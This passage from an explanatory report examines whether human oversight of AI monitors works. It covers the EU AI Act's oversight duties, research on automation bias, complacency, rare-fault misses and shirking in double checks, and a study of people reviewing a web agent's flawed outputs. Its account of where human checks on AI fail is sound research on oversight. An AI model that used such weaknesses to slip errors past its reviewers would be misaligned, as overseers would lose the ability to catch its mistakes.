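- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 then obliges the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a detection rate that overseers must meet. One overseer is generally enough, but for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, the Act normally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately.

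These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. A high-risk system that is in service before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

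The same regulation weakened a separate duty on training. Companies previously had to ensure their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". They must now take measures to support it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level.

Article 14 will apply to less infrastructure than its wording might suggest. Annex III covers AI used as a *safety component* in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, would narrow this to operators that a member state has formally designated as critical. They also exclude AI used only for cybersecurity, and so most of what a security operations centre uses. Safety components in nuclear energy production and in oil pipelines are outside the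 category too. Annex III does not list railways. EU rail law belongs to a group of product laws for which only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly, and Article 14 is not one of them.

The hard question for an automated monitor is whether it counts as a safety component. The draft includes software that detects abnormal behaviour or worn parts if missing them could lead directly to physical harm, but its examples seem to point both ways. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load, stability or shutdown, but not if it detects them "so that they are checked by the human operator", because it then only informs a decision. Predictive maintenance for a gas pipeline is also excluded, provided that separate safety systems keep working. The operator of a European power station with software like the boiler feed pump monitor could therefore argue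 either way.

The grid example is hard to reconcile with another part of the draft, where the European Commission states that human involvement does not affect whether a listed use is high-risk. Under that statement, a provider cannot avoid the rules just by adding a person. But in the grid example, the person who checks the anomalies is part of the reason the software falls outside the high-risk category. Article 14 therefore does not require that person to have the training, authority or information to check well.

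In its draft, the Commission also pays more attention to false alarms than to missed warnings. It gives the example of software that warns a grid control centre of coming outages, and correctly argues that a false warning would not cause an outage. But a missed warning could matter a great deal if the operators had come to depend on the software. The European Parliament and Council kept a second test in the amended Act, under which a component also counts as a safety component if its failure endangers health, safety or property. Under this test, a monitor might become a safety component because people have stopped checking for themselves. The Commission wrote its draft before the amendment became law, and does not discuss this possibility in the example.

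### What an overseer needs to be effective

Gaube and colleagues set out to define effective human oversight in a framework that came out of a 2025 seminar for computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks to an acceptable level, and its effectiveness as the reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. By this definition, an overseer who signs every form but prevents no harm is ineffective, even if they meet the legal requirements.

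Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways human supervision can be effective, each more demanding than the last. In *handover*, a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In *error detection*, a person notices bad output and decides whether to override it. In *synergy*, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, which requires the person to leave correct outputs alone as well as fix wrong ones. Handover depends mostly on the competence benefit, and the detection benefit comes from error detection. Synergy is close to the requirement that review add more detections than it loses by dismissing correct flags.

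They give five preconditions, three for monitoring and two for intervention:

- Information availability: the signs of a problem reach the overseer in time.
- Information detection: the overseer notices those signs, which poor displays, fatigue or lack of training can prevent.
- Information interpretation: the overseer judges correctly how likely and how serious the problem is.
- Oversight capability: the overseer has the authority, skill, willingness and grasp of the situation to act.
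- Intervention feasibility: a suitable action exists and is practical, given its cost, its own risks and the time left.

A plant can fail to meet the requirements for capability and feasible intervention even when its staff see the fault. An engineer who suspects a faulty bearing but cannot order a shutdown lacks capability. If the only remedy is an outage during peak winter demand, the intervention may not be feasible.

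The framework also separates oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people handle individual outputs as they appear. In the systemic layer, developers or engineers review results over days or weeks and may retrain or redesign the system. In a third, compliance staff enforce rules and contracts. The systemic layer can find weaknesses that no single operator could, because a miss that looks like bad luck to one shift may be part of a pattern across many shifts.

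Gaube and colleagues turned this into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Filling it in for hiring exposed a possible flaw in the oversight design, because two official overseers might each leave the work to the other. They did not test whether organisations that meet the five conditions suffer less harm, and they list several reasons for doubt: people are bad at watching passively for long periods, productivity targets can reward quick acceptance of AI output, and using AI may erode the expertise needed to oversee it. They think real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents.

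### Do the rules ask for something people cannot do?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argued that all of them rest on the false assumption that people will recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes. According to the research Green reviewed, people often follow bad recommendations and override good ones, and explanations of the algorithm's output do not reliably help.

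Green also argues that an ineffective rule can be worse than no rule. A promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person at the end of the process instead of on the agency or vendor that chose the system. Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan.

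One reply is that people fail at oversight because organisations set it up badly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises an account by Sterz and colleagues (2024), in which an overseer is effective if and only if they have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise the risk, control over their own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. On this view, Green's evidence shows what happens when one of these four requirements is missing. That may be right, but it is too easy to defend, because after any failure somebody can say that the overseer must have lacked knowledge or motivation. The reply is convincing only if researchers can measure the four requirements in advance and show that they predict who catches errors.

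Reviewers are also hard to motivate. Faas and colleagues gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to check borderline grades or answers where they expected the AI to be weak. The workshops collected opinions about a low-stakes task and did not measure how many errors people caught, so we can't tell from them which approach is better. However, the findings suggest that telling reviewers to check everything could reduce the motivation they need to do it.

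Johann Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that overseers are unreliable and proposes designing institutions to account for this. Laux separates people whose input is needed to make a decision from people who correct a decision the AI has already made, because the two fail in different ways. Laux borrows safeguards from democratic government, which does not assume that officials are trustworthy. Overseers would have to give reasons, serve for limited periods, share decisions and answer to someone else, although sharing decisions also invites social loafing. The proposal is close to Green's preference for institutional control.

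In defence of the AI Act, its requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, data quality, accuracy and robustness as well as human oversight. Under the Commission's draft, a provider gets no exemption merely for putting a person in the loop. This partly answers Green's worry about false reassurance, but leaves open whether that person will notice problems.

Green's case also draws mainly on government decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit or goes to jail before trial, where the right answer is often disputed or never becomes known. By contrast, a pump that someone wrongly declares healthy will eventually fail. Utilities can also seed known faults and count how many their reviewers find, so they can produce the evidence that Green demands more easily than most public agencies can. But a plant engineer may wait years for a serious fault that the monitor has missed,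 and so has far less chance to learn from experience how to recognise one than a benefits officer who sees errors every week.

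## Experiments on one person supervising an automated system

Long before anyone wrote rules for AI, psychologists were collecting the kind of evidence Green asks for. They put one person in charge of an automated system, make the system fail on purpose and count how often the person notices. They also assign people to different conditions, usually at random, so they can tell what caused a difference in the results. Most participants have been students working in simulators.

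### Vigilance and complacency

People are poor at watching for rare events even when they have no software to rely on. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that volunteers who watched a pointer tick round a dial for two hours missed more of its occasional double jumps after the first half hour.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran two experiments in which a total of 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the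 constant routine were substantially worse at catching its misses than those with the alternating one.

The lapse depended on people having other tasks. When monitoring was their only task, they were very efficient at catching the malfunctions the routine missed, whether or not its reliability varied. They could evidently see the malfunctions, and when they had other tasks they probably missed them because they were attending to the steering and the fuel. An engineer with an hour set aside for pump data may therefore do better than a control room operator who glances at the same data between other duties. A few half-hour sessions are too short to show whether that would still be true at the hundredth weekly review.

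### Omission and commission errors

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) distinguishes two ways an automated aid can mislead its user. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the aid did not detect it. In a *commission error*, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the 1999 paper's experiment.

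Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

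| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The top row shows automation bias clearly. On the same six events, h, the share of the monitor's misses that a person catches, was 0.97 for students working alone and 0.59 for students who had an aid running. Measuring h without the monitor can therefore greatly overestimate it.

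A trade-press article, Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), treated the gap as a reason for alarm about cockpit design. But the bottom row shows that the students gained more from the aid's correct announcements than they lost through its failures, because it was right far more often than it was wrong.

Neither row compares the aid alone with the aid plus a person, which is the comparison needed to measure the detection benefit, but the averages allow a rough estimate. If the software had carried out its own instructions, it would have handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. Students with the aid handled 88.67 correctly. They corrected about 5.6 of the aid's 12 failures but got about 5 events wrong where the aid was right, so supervision added less than one correct response in 100. The students also had a joystick to attend to, and a plant engineer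 with time to think might well do better. Still, the rates are close to the invented ones in the earlier worked example, where wrong dismissals also cancelled most of the gain.

These errors don't fit the usual explanation that people trust the machine too much. Students with the aid estimated on average that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. They relied on the aid despite underrating it, which makes it doubtful that telling reviewers about a monitor's weaknesses would be enough to make them check.

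### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

A sensible person with several duties will sometimes miss a fault, so a low catch rate does not prove that people checked too little. To call someone complacent, researchers need a standard for how much checking the task required. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) developed one in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. They simulated the life-support system of a space capsule and hid every reading until the participant clicked on it. They had also worked out which readings a person needed to confirm each possible diagnosis, so they could tell from the clicks whether someone had looked at enough evidence.

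In the first experiment, 56 engineering students trained for several hours and came back another day. Fourteen diagnosed faults by hand. The other 42 had an aid that diagnosed each fault and, in some versions, also listed or carried out the repair. Students with the aid chose the right repair at the first attempt almost every time, while the manual group did so about 91% of the time. After more than an hour and a half of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Thirteen of the 14 students without the aid diagnosed the same fault correctly.

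According to the click logs, 11 of those 18 students had opened every reading they needed, and the readings plainly contradicted the aid. These 11 students spent no longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right. Students who caught the error slowed down when the numbers stopped matching.

Manzey and colleagues suspected that the 11 had looked without taking anything in, so they ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis. Eleven of the 88 accepted it. Six of those had skipped necessary readings. The other five had opened everything, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the screen had shown a much lower one. Only the fifth knew about all the contradictory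 evidence and followed the aid anyway.

Auditing reviewers by their records can therefore miss failed reviews. A plant that checked signatures, or even logs of which screens an engineer had opened, would have passed most of the students who failed in the first experiment.

The second experiment also suggests a remedy. Half of the students met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid failed again at the end, 2 of these 44 followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. All the students had heard in training that the aid was imperfect and that they should check its diagnoses, so experiencing a failure had an effect beyond that of the warning. In the groups that worked longest, students' trust gradually recovered over many correct diagnoses, but their checking stayed nearly perfect. This supports using seeded faults in training, but the session lasted only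 about two hours, so the experiment doesn't show how often a plant would have to repeat the training.

In both experiments, the students already knew from an alarm that something was wrong and had to work out what it was. The results therefore apply most directly to reviewers who judge flags, and less directly to those looking for faults the monitor has missed, who get no alarm.

Expertise does not seem to protect people reliably from wrong automated advice. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots dealt with ice on the wing or tail. A decision aid helped the pilots when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than pilots with no aid, even though they could feel through the controls that the advice did not fit. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong suggestions from a computer made radiologists at every level of experience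 less accurate at reading mammograms.

### Rare faults

Serious faults are rare in a working plant, and rarity itself makes people miss things.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, from October 2025, lists later demonstrations with road hazards, baggage scans, skin lesions and mammograms.

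Part of the effect comes from sensible behaviour. Suppose a smudge is 20 times as likely to appear in an image with a target as in one without. If half of all images contain a target, an image with the smudge has a 95% chance of containing one. If 1% do, the chance is about 17%, and if one in 2,000 do, it is about 1%. A person who reports only what is probably real will report the smudge in the first case and ignore it in the other two. They therefore miss more targets when targets are rare, even though their eyesight is no worse.

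People who rarely find anything also start to answer "nothing there" more quickly. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), argued that many misses are hasty slips, and showed that the miss rate fell sharply when people could correct an answer. If they are right, an engineer who can reopen a report is less likely to miss a problem than the original experiments suggest.

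Professionals with real patients still miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a hospital screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were cancers. Readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. Haste may also have contributed to the misses in the clinic.

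The pattern also held for much rarer targets in a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players seemed to respond to how often each item appeared. A maintenance crew that sees worn bearings every month could keep spotting them but miss a kind of fault that appears once in ten years.

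A good monitor makes this worse by removing the faults it can recognise, so faults are rarer in the reports left for the reviewer. In the earlier batch of 10,000 reports, setting aside the flagged reports lowers the share with a fault from 0.5% to 0.05%. As d rises, h may therefore fall even if the remaining faults are no harder to see. An engineer reading a pump report works more slowly and with more context than someone scanning images for shapes, so the laboratory percentages may not carry over, but the direction of the effect probably does.

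Few remedies have worked. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including making people slow down and having two people search together. Only one helped, which was interrupting the work with bursts of common targets and telling people how they had done, and it also increased false alarms. That fits the smudge example, since people who expect more targets will report them on weaker evidence. A paper from January 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, still describes the effect as particularly stubborn. The October 2025 paper on motivation and feedback is more encouraging, but false feedback would be an odd method for a plant to rely on, because staff who discover the deception may stop believing any feedback. Seeded faults with accurate feedback are closer to the bursts that worked,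 though they would also bring some extra false alarms.

### Does the pair beat the better of the two?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between January 2020 and June 2023. For each result, they compared the combination with the person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), though it did better than people working without AI.

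For plants, the average matters less than whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. When people were better, adding the AI's help improved on either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person made performance worse. Combinations also tended to perform worse than the better of the two alone on decision tasks, and did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images. Reviewing a monitor's output is a decision task, and the monitor is often better than the reviewer on long streams of numbers, so the pooled evidence is a reason not to let reviewers overrule it freely.

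In a typical experiment, the person and the AI look at the same case and the person has the final say, so the results may not apply to other kinds of review. For example, an inspector who walks to the pump has evidence that the AI lacks, and a reviewer who can add flags but not cancel them cannot discard the AI's correct ones. The experiments also reflect the AI of their time, and systems have improved a great deal since mid-2023. If there is still a split between tasks where a person's final say reduces accuracy and tasks where it doesn't, more tasks now fall in the first group.

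### Control room operators with AI advice

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) studied a setting closer to infrastructure in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. In their experiment, 47 chemical engineering students ran a simulated formaldehyde plant while the researchers introduced faults, such as a failure of the pressure control on a methanol tank. Every participant had alarms and written procedures on screen. About half also had an AI panel that named the likely root cause, sometimes before any alarm, and recommended an action, in some cases with an exact valve setting.

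Students with the AI reacted faster, recovered the plant sooner and made more accurate adjustments. They also faced fewer alarms because they often dealt with the problem earlier. The final severity of the incidents was nearly the same in both groups.

It is unclear how the AI affected students' situational awareness, meaning their understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. Abbas and colleagues write in their summary that the AI improved it, but in their comparison of the two groups they report that it was lower with the AI, and they warn of over-reliance. The detailed comparison deserves more weight than the summary, though neither is strong evidence.

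A larger limitation is that the AI did not give bad advice. Abbas and colleagues treated its recommended settings as ideal and scored students partly on how closely they matched them, so a student who followed the advice without thinking would have done very well. The experiment is good evidence that correct advice helps inexperienced operators, but it gives no estimate of h.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) describe, in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, how 92 people, mostly master's students, used the same simulator with four different sets of tools. Complacency was not the main problem. Several participants did not notice the AI's suggestion at first, and many preferred the on-screen procedures and turned to the AI only when time was short. Some tried to follow both, thought that the two conflicted, and gave up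 on the AI. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to attend only to the reactor alarm while others were sounding, and none of them managed to. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue.

These observations don't include counts of how often each thing happened, but they are still a useful corrective. Ignoring an AI's correct warning causes the same harm as dismissing its flags, and an operator can do that on one shift and follow a wrong recommendation on the next.

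### Finding errors in the work of AI agents

After an AI agent finishes a long task, a reviewer has to check its steps as well as its answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of review, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser on a person's behalf and records its actions with screenshots.

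In the first study, participants supervised the agent while it ran several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Participants noticed this in three of the six, but none of those three attempts produced the right figure.

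The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. With a flowchart of its steps, participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65%. The designs were tested on different tasks, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap. The participants' explanations may be more informative, since people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. An engineer who reads an agent's tidy maintenance report could easily make the same mistake, because a sensible list of inspections is weak evidence that each one was done properly.

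For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the requirements and assumptions into a new display, with links to the evidence, and compared it with the ordinary record. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and could freely check them on the web. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary record and 77% with the new display, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each. The whole difference came from two correct answers that participants rejected when using the ordinary record.

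With the new display, people who found an error found it faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. A plant that chose a display by timing its reviewers or asking which they preferred might therefore pick the new one and catch no more errors. These participants also knew they were there to judge correctness, and half the cases contained an error. Someone who checks an agent that is right 99 times in 100 will probably catch fewer than half of its errors.

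### Licensed operators and the dispute over more automation

Many researchers believe that when automation does more of the work, results are better while it functions and worse when it fails. On this view, a system that diagnoses and repairs a fault brings better results than one that only raises an alarm when both work, and worse results when both fail. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, after the saying "the bigger they are, the harder they fall." The main support for it is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, which covered 18 experiments.

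Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that results based largely on students and simplified tasks would hold in real control rooms. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported on licensed nuclear operators who ran a realistic plant simulator with different amounts of automation. The expected trade-off did not appear, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers of complex plants should not assume that the trade-off seen in the laboratory will occur.

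Wickens, Onnasch, Sebok and Manzey replied in the same journal that the experiment was not a proper test. They objected to the kind of automation Jamieson and Skraaning had chosen, their measure of situational awareness and the lack of a measure of routine performance. They also argued that the operators' own ratings supported the lumberjack effect, and that there may have been too few operators to detect it.

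The point about sample size is strong, since a small study can find no effect even when the effect is large. But licensed operators are scarce and simulator time is expensive, so the effect's defenders also have little evidence from such operators. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that the burden of proof should not fall only on the doubters.

The dispute over whether more automation makes failures worse matters less for manual review than the heated exchange suggests, because reviewers can miss an automated system's mistakes at every level of automation. Manzey and colleagues found that students followed the wrong diagnosis about as often when the aid only diagnosed as when it also made the repair. If Jamieson and Skraaning are right, a plant need not fear each additional step of automation, but it would still have to measure how many of the system's misses its operators catch.

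### From the laboratory to the plant

The advantage of these experiments over every other kind of evidence on review is random assignment. When students with an aid miss events that students without one catch, the aid is the reason. It is harder to attribute a missed event to the aid from accident reports, because the crew, the plant and the weather also differ between cases.

The size of an effect may be different outside the laboratory. Manzey and colleagues point out that reliance on a real system develops over months or years, and that they had to compress it into hours. Years of practice could make engineers better at catching a monitor's errors, because they know what a healthy pump looks like, or worse, because they may have seen the monitor proved right a thousand times. The experiments can't show which effect is larger. They also leave the effect of higher stakes unclear, since Manzey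 and colleagues paid their participants 70 euros and no one's life was at risk. Operators responsible for people's lives may take more care, although the radiologists' missed cancers show that care doesn't prevent every error.

Very low base rates are the hardest condition to reproduce. Suppose researchers want each participant to face 20 faults that a monitor has missed, at the earlier example's rate of one in 2,000 reports. Each participant would have to read 40,000 reports, which at five minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours, or around two years of full-time work. Experimenters therefore make faults far more common than any plant would tolerate, and the low-prevalence effect implies that their participants catch a larger share of misses than they would on the job.

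## Experiments on two or more people sharing a check

When two people share a check, each may check less carefully because the other is checking too, which reduces the benefit of adding a second reviewer. Suppose that each person catches 80% of the faults when working alone, and that the two succeed or fail independently. If both keep that rate when they share the check, the second person catches 80% of the 20% that the first missed, so together they catch 96%. If sharing lowers each person's rate to about 55%, the pair catches 1 − 0.45², or about 80%, the same as one person working alone.

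More generally, if a person working alone catches a share h of the faults, a pair does no better than that person once each partner's share falls to

1 − √(1 − h)

Two reviewers who would each catch 95% of faults alone have little room to slacken, because the pair is no better than one working alone once both drop to 78%. Reviewers who would each catch 20% alone can fall to about 11% before the gain is lost. Adding a second reviewer is therefore safer where a single reviewer is weak, provided that the two do not miss the same faults. Littlewood and colleagues' covariance term applies to two people as well as to two methods, and engineers with the same training who look at the same trend lines will tend to miss the same faults.

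### Sagan's case against adding people

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear sites. Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. Don Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarises Sagan's three reasons. One event can disable all the backups at once, as when damage to one part of a DC-10's fuselage cut every hydraulic line. People shirk when they know others are checking. People who feel safer also take more risks, so a plant might postpone a repair because two teams are watching the pump.

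Sagan illustrated shirking with a simple model. A lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everybody's effectiveness. Matthew Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on the subtraction. Bunn tried letting each extra guard reduce everyone's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current value instead. The three assumptions give these chances that at least one guard succeeds:

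| Guards | Minus 15 points each time | Minus 15% each time | Minus 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even in Sagan's version, two people do better than one. The collapse at six people comes from an assumption nobody had measured, and Bunn pointed out that extra people can also make each other more effective. Some guards at US plants, for example, had said they would probably run from an attack because they felt outgunned. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a growing guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but a simulation cannot measure how much real people shirk.

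Norman's engineering example is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews, and Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem. That may be true, but if they all worked from the same documents, they could have missed the error even without making less effort.

### What people do when they think a colleague is checking

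In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, the Berlin psychologists Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) measured shirking directly. They had 36 people, nearly all students, work in a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. Participants ordered chemicals, changed coolant and watched an automated system that assessed reaction chambers and announced what it would do. They could verify each of its 144 assessments by clicking to open two readings. Some participants worked alone, while others learned that a partner at the next workstation was watching the same system and that only the team's result would count.

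People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 assessments on average, while those who thought they shared the task checked 85. Pairs covered 125 between them, counting any assessment that either partner had checked, but this was not significantly more than 112 (p = 0.18). If both partners had checked independently and as often as people did alone, they would have covered about 137, so pairs achieved about half of the possible gain. The study had few participants, so the lack of significance is only weak evidence that there was no real gain. However, most of the pairs' advantage disappeared over time. They were clearly ahead for about the first eight minutes, but then people working alone began to check more and people in pairs checked slightly less.

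The automation in that experiment never failed, so the experiment measured how much people checked but not how many failures they missed. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Dietlind Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments that included failures. People who shared the task and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair's combined result was no better than one person's. When people sharing the task expected feedback on their individual performance, each checked about as much as someone working alone, and the pair did better than one person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) reports an earlier experiment of the same kind, in which expecting feedback reduced the effect of sharing the task.

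By the formula above, a 25% drop in each person's detection rate cancels the benefit of adding a second person only if one person alone catches about 89% of the failures. If one person alone catches 60%, two people who each catch a quarter less still catch about 70% together. In the Berlin task, one diligent person could verify almost everything, so a partner had little to add. Faults that a plant's monitor has missed are probably much harder to find, so two somewhat less careful people could still catch more of them than one careful person.

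### Crews in a simulated cockpit

Letting partners talk to each other does not necessarily improve their performance. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) compared crews with people flying alone on the simulated flying task described earlier, again with an imperfect aid. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss events the aid did not announce and to follow its wrong instructions.

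Skitka's report to NASA describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 48 pairs and 48 people working alone. In each pair, one partner flew and pressed all the buttons, while the other helped watch the instruments and worked through a sheet of multiplication problems. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and having a second crew member made no significant difference to either. Both partners had the same aid, so it could mislead both at once.

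The experiment also tested simpler remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions had no effect. People who were taught about the two kinds of error beforehand followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they were no better at noticing what the aid had failed to announce. It seems easier to train people to doubt a flag than to check when there isn't one, and for manual review, missing unflagged problems is the more important failure.

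McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, searched for every quantitative comparison outside healthcare and found only nine. None showed that two people detected errors better than one. Two of the studies were in aviation and three in chemical manufacturing, so the review probably includes several of the experiments above and should not count as separate confirmation.

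### Checking after a colleague or a robot

In many workplaces, one person checks after another. Cymek and Manzey (2022) studied this arrangement with people who checked the quality of simulated chemical products in sequence. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports that the second inspectors could see that the first hardly ever made a mistake. The second inspectors checked less and less often and missed more of the remaining defects than people who inspected alone. A *blinded* second check, in which the second person does not see the first person's result, would remove that cue, although a colleague's reputation might still lead the second person to check less.

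In the 2023 experiment, the first inspector was a robot arm. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and bad soldering. The images were blurred except for a small square that moved with the mouse, so the software could record where people looked. The robot only pretended to inspect. The researchers supplied its marks, which covered every defect in the first 240 images but left out five in the last 80. People who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average (h = 0.66), and people who had no robot partner found 4.2 (h = 0.85).

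Both groups uncovered around 90% of each image and took the same time, although Cymek and colleagues had predicted that people would search less of each board, or search more quickly, after a robot. Both groups also said that they had tried hard and felt responsible. The researchers suspect that people checking after the robot kept moving the mouse while paying less attention, like the students in the previous section who opened the right readings without taking them in.

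Social loafing is only one possible explanation. For three quarters of the session, people in the robot group had no defects of their own to find, while people working alone saw 24 in every 80 images. The low-prevalence effect would predict more misses in the robot group even if nobody thought of the robot as a teammate. The statistical evidence is also weak, because the published p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give roughly 0.07. Cymek and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people filled gift bags alone, with another person or with a robot, and worked equally well in all three cases.

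The best remedy for a plant depends on which explanation is right. If people slacken because they feel the robot shares the responsibility, naming a responsible person should help. If they miss defects because they have stopped expecting any, naming someone won't help, and seeded faults are the better remedy. A 2026 set of experiments, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, gives some reason to doubt the first explanation. In one of them, 302 people considered a case of discrimination in bank lending and rated their own responsibility at 48 out of 100 when their teammate was an AI, compared with 41 when it was a person. But feeling responsible for an outcome is different from checking carefully, as the robot experiment suggests.

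### Double checks in hospitals and at a nuclear site

Hospitals provide most of the field evidence, because many require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Nurses nearly always carried out the required double checks. Most were *primed*, meaning the second nurse had some idea of the expected answer before checking. Primed checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with single checks. Each primed check took 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

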